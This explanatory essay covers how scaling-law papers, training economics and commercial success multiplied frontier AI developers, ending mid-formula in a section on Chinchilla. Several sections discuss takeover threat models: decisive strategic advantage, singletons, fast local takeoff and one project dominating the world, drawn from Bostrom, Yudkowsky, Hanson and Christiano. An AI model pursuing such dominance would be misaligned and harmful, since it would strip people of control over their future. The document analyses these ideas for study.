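# How published scaling results and commercial success drew many rivals into frontier AI

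## Frontier projects, training costs and the idea of a decisive lead

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at its release. The field that developed after 2020 has many more competitors than much of the early writing on advanced AI expected. That writing assumed that a small number of organisations would seriously try to build such systems, and that one of them might get so far ahead that the others no longer mattered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, lists examples of current language systems from twelve developers, based not only in the United States and China but also in Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland.

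Those twelve are far from equal, however. Whether having so many rivals makes a decisive lead less likely depends on how far apart they are and how long they can afford to keep up. Both depend on how developers build the models.

### How developers train a large language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its core is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. Text enters and leaves the network as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of a word.

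In pretraining, software sets the network's weights automatically, using an immense collection of text, much of it from the internet. The network receives stretches of this text and, for each position, outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The software compares this output with the actual next token, calculates the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the result is a "base model", which can continue almost any kind of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

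Post-training then makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and reward it for responses that human raters prefer and for solving mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Post-training needs less computing than pretraining but more human labour. The same report found that from January 2025 improvements came increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

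Developers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. "Compute" means either a count of such operations or the chips that perform them. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, two to pass the token through the network and four to work out how each weight should change:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

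Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's error from these quantities.

To convert FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026) divide the total by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply by the chip's hourly price. Their article for the research group Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, uses Nvidia's H800 as the standard chip, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. They assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that peak and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 per cent and $2, training the model in the example takes 6.7 million chip-hours and costs about $13.5 million.

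Frontier training runs are much larger than the example. The largest one Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eighty times as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Costs before and after the first sale

A developer pays for all of this before it has anything to sell, and the finished model may disappoint. The training run that produces the released model is also the smaller part of the cost. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and models that were never released. Final runs accounted for about 23 per cent of this spending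 at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

This matters for rivals because a follower who learns from the leader which ideas work can skip part of the search. Followers should then spend a larger share of their money on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share also drops to about 12 per cent if its video models are excluded. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

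Unlike training, running a finished model, known as inference, costs money with every answer. Each token of output takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the 100-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about one thirty-billionth of its pretraining compute. After thirty billion answers, a number that popular products reach, inference has used as much compute as the training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's users at around a billion and finds that the company's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and inference. "Reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, raise inference costs further.

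Epoch AI compiled figures on both kinds of cost and on income for three companies. The figures for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are based on press reports of its projections late in the year. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs when they went public.

| Company and period | Compute for R&D ($ million) | Compute for inference ($ million) | Revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 4,500 |
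| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 53 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 27 |

All three earned more from customers than they spent on the computing to serve them. The difference fell far short of research and development costs in every case, so investors had to supply the rest. A developer also has little time to earn the money back, because the price of a given quality of output drops quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 280-fold fall in inference costs between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens.

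Chips and buildings are an additional expense. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, own little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Renting spreads the expense over time, but developers must still commit early. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute and needs annual revenue on the same scale to recoup the money.

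The money spent on training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters. Some developers keep that file private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish it, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can then download the parameters and run the model on their own or rented chips, paying for inference but not for training. The developer cannot recall the file afterwards. Competitors can also capture some of the value of a closed model through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it does not by itself advance the frontier.

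### Decisive strategic advantage

The usual term for an unbeatable lead, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes a definition of it as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes permanence an explicit condition, describing an ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely.

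Either way, the bar is very high. A profitable monopoly does not meet it, nor does a year at the top of every benchmark. Even the power to cause enormous destruction may not be enough. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, points out that domination may require that nobody else can successfully attack the holder, now or later. It also stresses that the advantage is relative, so a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today.

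A decisive lead is relative, so it depends more on the distance to the nearest rival than on the leader's absolute level. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Katja Grace (2014) describes the condition as a big enough gap between one project's capability and that of the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with numbered capability levels. AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a world whose best alternative is at level 15, but give no such power over a competitor only slightly behind.

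The same lead in months, however, can mean a small or large gap in capability, depending on how fast AI is advancing. If the leader advances two levels a year, a rival six months behind trails by one level. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research and the leader advances forty levels a year, the same rival trails by twenty. This is why Bostrom tied a frontrunner's chances to the speed of progress. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a similar point from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Close rivals are therefore weaker protection against a decisive lead if progress suddenly accelerates than if it stays steady.

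The number of rivals also affects whether one project can gain a decisive lead. In a reply that accompanies Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its technological edge outweighs its smaller size. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. The argument is strongest when the followers share knowledge. If each works in secret, their efforts do not add up, and the best-placed follower is the main limit on the leader.

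### Counting rivals by aim, resources and capability

A count of "AI projects" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what qualified as a project. The loosest test is a developer's stated aim. *Demonstrating Restraint* observes that several American developers explicitly intend to build AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and that some actors in other countries are interested too. But any company can announce this aim, and a company that has it may prefer to keep quiet.

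Counting by resources means identifying who has the money and the chips. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by comparing peak operations per second. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, which would put it well behind OpenAI or well ahead.

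The result also depends on whether one counts the owners of chips or their users. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, five hyperscalers (companies with very large cloud data centres), together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Only Google and Meta appear on both lists.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cautions that the five developers with the most compute do not necessarily have the best models. It judged DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding in May 2026, though DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic a few months before. The mismatch between compute and capability is larger between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* puts American AI computing infrastructure at about ten times China's and finds that this has not produced a durable gap in capability. For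 that reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) in principle counts both the developers with the most compute and those with less whose models are globally competitive, such as the leading Chinese laboratories, as frontier developers. Capability is also hard to measure. Models are strong at some tasks and weak at similar ones, and test scores predict practical usefulness poorly, so careful observers can disagree about which developers are level.

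An invented field of six organisations shows how far the counts can diverge.

| Organisation | Stated aim | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Lag behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Frontier models | 1,500,000 | None |
| Birch | Frontier models | 900,000 | 14 months |
| Cedar | Models for its own products | 1,200,000 | 20 months |
| Dogwood | Frontier models | 60,000 | 2 months |
| Elm | Frontier models | 20,000 | No model yet |
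| Fir | Frontier models | 5,000 | 24 months |

There are five rivals if we count by stated aim (all but Cedar), three if we require at least 500,000 H100-equivalents (Alder, Birch and Cedar), and two if we require a model within three months of the best (Alder and Dogwood). A newspaper could truthfully report any of these numbers, but only Alder meets all three criteria.

Dogwood's model is evidence that 500,000 chips was too strict a requirement for building something close to the frontier, though with so few chips Dogwood may struggle to serve many customers or explore new ideas. Here, a "serious project" means an organisation with the stated aim, the money and the computing power to build a frontier model. Alder and Birch qualify, as does Dogwood if it can pay for its next model, but Cedar does not, despite having many chips.

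### Entry and parity

Entry means training a large model at all, and parity means matching the best models of the day. In the invented field, five organisations have entered and two are at parity, counting Dogwood, which is two months behind. High costs could therefore keep most companies from reaching parity without keeping them from entering, and evidence about either is weak evidence about the other. Whether a project has a decisive lead depends mainly on whether others are at parity, although an entrant with money may reach it later.

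A developer has to enter the field only once, but it must keep spending to stay level with the best models, because they keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer that matched the largest training run one year and then repeated runs of the same size would be using a fifth of the frontier's compute the next year and a twenty-fifth the year after. Better methods and distillation can make up some of the difference.

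## How many AGI projects early AI risk writing expected

Much of the early writing on AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. It covers what the first AGI would do in far more depth than how many organisations would try to build one. By 2019, critics had a stock summary of the scenario it described. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) paraphrased that summary as "a single AI built by a single AI project". The critics had Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom in mind. Both thought the development of AGI would end in roughly this way, but that does not mean they expected only one project, or only a few, to attempt it.

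### Good's first machine

The idea that the first project might be the only one that matters goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make" (reproduced on organism.earth). He thought the explosion more likely than not to happen in the twentieth century.

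If that is right, it hardly matters who would have come second, and Good could make his argument without knowing how many teams were trying. But his remarks on cost suggest that there would be several. He thought it uneconomical to build a machine with only ordinary intellectual abilities, but fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He started from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and he valued an ultraintelligent machine far above that. Any government or large company that believed these figures would have had a strong reason to build one. However, Good was writing about the machine's value to the world, not about who would own it. He referred to a single first machine as a simplification, not as a forecast about the industry.

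### Yudkowsky's argument for a local takeoff

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that one project would leave the others behind. He made the case most fully in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, which the institute later published as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, 2013). They disagreed about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to be fast, taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and local. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an outline of a technical report he wrote in 2013, "local" means that a single project takes off, and "global" means that the whole economy does.

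His argument for speed begins with compound interest. Suppose that a bond pays a fixed amount m each year and its owner spends the money. Total earnings after t years are

y = m × t

which is a straight line. If the owner buys more bonds with the earnings instead, growth depends on what has already accumulated:

dy/dt = m × y, so y = e^(mt) for a starting value of 1

Yudkowsky argued that people have so far used their brains to improve technology but have not used technology to redesign their brains. An AI that rewrites its own code would be improving the system that makes the improvements. In *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts in the debate, he predicted that this process would either run out of improvements quickly or accelerate far beyond human timescales. He thought growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

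A reader objected that the equation contains no such dividing line, because m can take any value. That is correct as far as the equation goes. In a 2014 post on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy at about fifteen years, which corresponds to an m of about 0.046 a year. A system that doubled every week would have an m of about 36, nearly 800 times as large, but its growth would also be exponential, and the equation is equally consistent with both rates.

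Yudkowsky did not offer the equation as a model of a real AI, and he accepted that nobody could calculate the path of a takeoff. He answered a similar objection by arguing that an astronomer who cannot predict an asteroid's exact course can still estimate how small a region it must pass through to hit the Earth. His evidence that only a small range of takeoff paths would keep to a human pace came mainly from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, yet they can do vastly more than a chimpanzee's. This suggests that modest design changes can produce large jumps in ability, though evolution is weak evidence about engineering.

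Yudkowsky argued separately for locality, starting from the fact that there were many AGI projects. The designs researchers presented at AGI conferences varied so much that he found it hard to imagine any two of the systems exchanging what they had learned. Two AIs might each see an apple and form a concept of it, but neither could use the other's concept directly. Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to pass on, since each would fit only the system it was written for. A project whose AI improved itself would therefore keep both the improvement and any further improvements it made possible, while its rivals gained nothing.

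Yudkowsky therefore assumes many projects and concludes that a single one will win. His premise about sharing has held up poorly, because distillation works even between models that differ internally, with text as a common format. But distillation would do little to help a follower in a takeoff that lasted a week, so his conclusion could still hold if he was right about speed.

### Bostrom on frontrunners and lags

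*Superintelligence* is more explicit about rivals. In chapter 5, Bostrom asks whether one project will be able to establish a "singleton", which Grace's summary defines as a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. He found that in earlier technological races the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. According to Hanson's review, his examples are nuclear weapons and rockets, which different nations acquired years or decades apart.

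Bostrom then compared these lags with the length of a takeoff. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely. If the leader is a year ahead and takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before the second project starts. If takeoff lasts longer, a second project may start its own before the leader finishes, but Bostrom argued that it could still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence, because progress accelerates during takeoff. Watching the leader closely might not be enough for a rival to keep up. According to a reader's comment on Grace's summary, Bostrom thought that the rival would still need months to change its approach.

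Bostrom accepted that there might be several projects, as Hanson's review acknowledged. But he wrote that without extensive collaboration beforehand, "a single project would undergo the transition alone". He based this on the speed of takeoff and the usual size of the lags between projects, not on an assumption that few would try.

Bostrom also did not assume that the successful project had to be big. He thought that routes to superintelligence other than AI would probably need a large project, but that if the necessary insights for AI built up in open research, a small team might be able to complete the work. Governments could easily monitor the largest projects and might take control of them, but they would struggle to find a small one that had been secret from the beginning, so there could be more projects than anyone knew about. (In a later paper, he argued that open research could tighten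 a race.) Still, his examples of lags were state programmes with very few competitors, and a reader could easily get the impression that AI would also have few.

In chapter 11, "Multipolar scenarios", Bostrom considers what happens if no single power emerges from the transition. Most of the chapter is about what would then happen to wages when machines can do all the work, and to incomes when digital workers can copy themselves. He also discusses how a singleton might still form later, for example by treaty or after a second technological leap. He takes an outcome with several powers seriously, but gives no estimate in the chapter of how many laboratories would produce it.

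### When the number of rivals stops mattering

Yudkowsky and Bostrom could both leave the number of projects open because a short enough takeoff makes it unimportant. How short depends on how close together the projects are, and here the number comes back in. Suppose that N equally capable projects would each reach the start of takeoff at a random time within the same two years. The average gap between the first and the second is then

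24 ÷ (N + 1) months

The gap between the first and second projects is four months with five projects and one month with 23. A one-week takeoff would usually end before the second project began its own, either way. A three-month takeoff would usually end before then with five projects, but not with 23. Extra rivals therefore protect against moderately fast takeoffs, but offer almost no protection against very fast ones.

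Hanson had made a similar point without the arithmetic in 2008, in a list of factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. He wrote that with more competitors, the best exceeds the second best by less but the average by more. The same is true in the example, where the average project starts its takeoff after twelve months, so the leader is eight months ahead of the average with five projects and eleven months ahead with 23.

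All of this assumes that the projects are equally capable. Adding twenty hobbyists to a field of three large laboratories would barely change the gap between the top two projects.

The main disagreement in this literature was about speed. Grace observed that people who doubted that one AI project would dictate the future often rejected the premise that a project could plausibly become more capable than the rest of the world in less than a month.

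### Hanson and Christiano's expectation of close competition

Hanson began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to improve its tools, shares nothing, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought that Engelbart had the crucial ideas, but that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

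Hanson's list of factors also covers how far apart rivals end up. Information leaks let competitors copy the best, and shared standards help them understand what leaks. Competitors spread out more when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. Hanson thought that information had become much leakier over history, and that this was the main reason farming and industry had produced less one-sided results than some earlier transitions. Yudkowsky agreed that every factor on the list mattered. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress, and gave most weight to that and to the tendency of early wins to make later ones easier.

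Hanson repeated his objection when Bostrom's book came out. He argued that a project can overtake the world only if it innovates faster than the rest of the world combined, and everyone else is already trying to innovate. Better software may help people write better software, but it helps people outside the project too. A project that keeps its results to itself, he added, also gives up the revenue that would let it grow. He compared one team inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry" and waving it about in a town square.

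Hanson's predictions have held up only in part. He thought that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which was far too slow. Yudkowsky also took him to expect many specialised AIs that trade skills with each other, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson's view. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI that could do research in biology, say, but could not learn many other jobs, and the leading systems are general. But they come from several competing companies, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Hanson also remarked that most progress in software seemed to follow cheaper hardware, and that the choice of overall architecture rarely made a huge difference. Both remarks fit a field in which a newcomer with enough chips can get close to the leaders.

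Paul Christiano expected close competition for more ordinary economic reasons. His reply to Bostrom, which Grace published, pointed out that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A technology is more useful the more widely its owner deploys it, so a small group that is ahead will normally sell or lease its technology. War gives groups a reason not to sell to their enemies, but it also pushes them into coalitions that share technology, until at most a handful of factions remain. Anyone who expects AI to give a small group a decisive advantage must therefore explain why AI is different.

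Christiano did allow for exceptions. If one resource suddenly became far more valuable than anybody had expected, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. AI research capacity might be such a resource. He thought this fairly unlikely, and less likely still if people communicated clearly about what was coming.

Neither Hanson nor Christiano predicted a specific number of AI laboratories. Hanson's argument is about an economy full of toolmakers and Christiano's is about the diffusion of technology, and both are compatible with only a few companies building the largest systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a gradual takeoff in which ordinary political and economic competition mostly decides the outcome, but makes an exception for a few big actors, such as the American and Chinese governments and perhaps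 Google.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

During this debate, very few organisations were both trying to build AGI and rich enough to have a chance. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the declared aim of "solving intelligence" and then using it to solve other problems. Most of the AI industry was then working on narrower products. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave it one of the largest computing budgets in the world.

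OpenAI began partly as a response to Google. Sam Altman proposed it to Elon Musk in a May 2015 email that became public years later in a lawsuit between them. Altman wrote that if nobody could stop the development of AI, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit laboratory. In 2017, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one.

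Fear of a single winner thus helped create a second contender. Someone who expects the first AGI project to take everything, and who distrusts the leading project, has a reason to start another. The founders' stated motives fit this single-winner view well, but their new project made the field less like the one that view describes.

### Counting the projects in 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried to count every AGI project in the world, partly because a game-theoretic model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues had implied that more competing teams would make a race more dangerous. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, across 37 countries.

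For the 2020 survey, the researchers searched the web, academic databases, earlier surveys and the proceedings of AGI conferences. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, neither of which Baum had used in 2017. To qualify, a project had to describe itself as working on AGI or be trying to build something that others would regard as AGI. It also had to have published some sign of activity in the previous three years, even if only a website update. The researchers set aside another 39 projects that advertised an interest in AGI but showed little evidence of working on it.

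The number of AGI projects barely changed between 2017 and 2020. Most of the apparent growth from 45 to 72 came from better search methods. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 24 had already existed in 2017, and the researchers raised their count for that year to 70. With the old search methods, they would have found only 13 of the 39, for a 2020 total of 46.

The researchers also sorted the projects by size, judging this mainly by the number of full-time staff and partly by funding, publications and other signs.

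| Size | Full-time staff (approximate) | 2017, original list | 2017, revised list | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Small-medium | 5 to 15 | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium-large | 30 to 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The number of large projects is four in every column. The wider search found dozens of small teams, some apparently one person's hobby, but no large project that Baum had missed. In 2020 nearly three-quarters of the projects had about fifteen full-time staff or fewer, and the largest had more than a hundred times as many people as the smallest.

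Of the four large projects, only DeepMind, backed by Google, and OpenAI, backed by Microsoft, were competing to build general-purpose AI systems. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic efforts in Lausanne to simulate biological brains in computers, both initiated by the neuroscientist Henry Markram. The two medium-large projects were the AI group at Microsoft Research and a San Francisco company called Vicarious.

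Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that staff size is only a rough proxy for a project's capacity to build AGI, since projects often do not publish their funding or computing power. A serious project needs both, as well as the aim of building AGI, and the survey measures neither directly. The survey used public information, so it could also have missed a secret military project, although the researchers found no sign that any government was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

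With those reservations, "few serious projects" is a fair description of the field between 2015 and 2020. The reason was simpler than the ones Yudkowsky and Bostrom gave. Few people or companies had both the money and the intention to build AGI, even though no takeoff had eliminated the competition.

The survey also has evidence of how quickly that could change. Fitzgerald and colleagues looked carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter and found none. They classed Google Brain, Google's other big AI laboratory, as mainly working on narrow AI. They also left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless the developers said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many of these projects to examine individually, and the researchers thought it unremarkable that many people were working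 on deep learning.

The rule made sense for a survey of intentions, but it excluded many of the organisations best placed to enter the field. A company with thousands of engineers, its own data centres and a deep learning group already had most of what it needed to train a large general-purpose model. Amazon and Alibaba had no AGI project in 2020, but both later built such models.

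## What the published scaling results told outsiders, 2017 to 2022

A company with data centres and deep learning engineers still needed a reason to spend heavily on a single very large model. Researchers knew that more data and larger networks usually helped, but not how much better a model would become for ten times the money. Between 2017 and 2022, teams at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind measured this and published their formulas. Their papers gave other developers a legible path, meaning a route to better models that outsiders can understand from public evidence well enough to budget for.

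Most of the formulas predict a language model's loss, the error that pretraining reduces. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A loss of 2 is about the uncertainty of a choice among e² ≈ 7.4 equally likely tokens. Even an ideal model would have some loss, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

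### Baidu's learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained the best existing network designs on increasing portions of a dataset, roughly doubling the amount each time. For each portion, they searched for the size of model that made the fewest errors on examples held back from training. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time on graphics chips.

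In all four areas the error followed a power law,

error = α × m^β

where m is the number of training examples and β is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls. Earlier theory mostly predicted a β of −0.5 or −1, but the measured values were much closer to zero. For speech recognition β was about −0.30, so halving the error took ten times the data. For models that predict the next word it was about −0.066, so halving the loss would take roughly 39,000 times the data.

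Two quite different network designs for predicting words had almost the same β, and a better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues concluded that progress through new designs often depends on "unreliable epiphany", while a company can simply decide to collect more data and buy more computing power. They added that the curves might let developers project how much compute a given accuracy would require. However, the paper gave little encouragement to build large language models, which had the flattest curves of all.

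### OpenAI's power laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on language models built with the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. They fitted a separate law for each of three quantities, assuming in each case that the other two were not limiting the model's performance.

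| Limiting quantity | Fitted law for the loss L | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens (D) | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% |
| Compute (C) | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% |

N excludes the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, and C is measured in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). The law for compute assumes the developer picks the best model size for each compute budget. It held over eight orders of magnitude.

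These laws were useful to imitators because they depended little on the details of the network. Making a model forty times wider relative to its depth changed the loss by only a few per cent. The paper also gave a rule for estimating compute, six operations per parameter per token, which outsiders could apply to published models.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended how to spend a growing compute budget, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that as compute (C) grew, the best model size rose in proportion to C^0.73 and the number of tokens in proportion to C^0.27. By these figures, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

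"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" offered no theory to explain its laws and warned that it was hard to know when to trust them. It also showed that the laws eventually contradict each other. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, the compute law starts to predict a lower loss than the data law allows. At least one of the laws must fail by that point, although the point could be ten times higher or lower.

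### GPT-3

OpenAI soon trained a much larger model, GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3, the largest, took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of six, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with at most a slight deviation.

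The paper also reported that lower loss brought better performance on language tasks. Developers had previously adapted a pretrained model to each new task by training it on thousands of labelled examples or more. GPT-3 could often perform a new task given only an instruction and 10 to 100 examples in its input, with no change to its weights. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly without examples and 71.2 per cent with them, compared with 68.0 per cent for the best specially trained system. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it raised the record from 68.0 to 86.4 per cent.

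The results were uneven, however. On another question-answering test, Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9 per cent, against 44.5 per cent for a specialised system that could look up documents. It also did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Still, because a single model could attempt so many tasks, a company could spread the cost of one expensive training run over many products.

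### Chinchilla's different recipe

In 2022 DeepMind found that developers who followed OpenAI's guidance on scaling were wasting much of their compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

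The researchers estimated the best division of compute between model size and training text in three ways. First, they trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time and found the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they set nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each. Models of intermediate size had the lowest loss, because the smallest had too little capacity and the largest used up the budget on too little text. Third, they fitted one formula to all the results.

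All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should increase in about equal proportion. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.50, C^0.49 or C^0.46, depending on the method, well below Kaplan's C^0.73. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model with roughly three times the parameters on roughly three times the text.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it over a run, and the model improves most if this schedule ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through training. A run scheduled to end at that point would have reached a lower loss, so their comparison of training lengths was biased. They had also used smaller models, many with fewer than 100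 million parameters.

DeepMind could test the new recipe directly because it had already trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, the three methods put the best model size at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues built a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. This was a demanding test because it used nearly 200 times as much compute as any run in their second experiment.

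Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent, against 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. Forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4 per cent. Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size, which made it much cheaper to use. But the comparison rested on a single pair of large training runs, and Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm than Gopher, so the new recipe may not account for the whole improvement.

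### From a compute budget to a predicted loss

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

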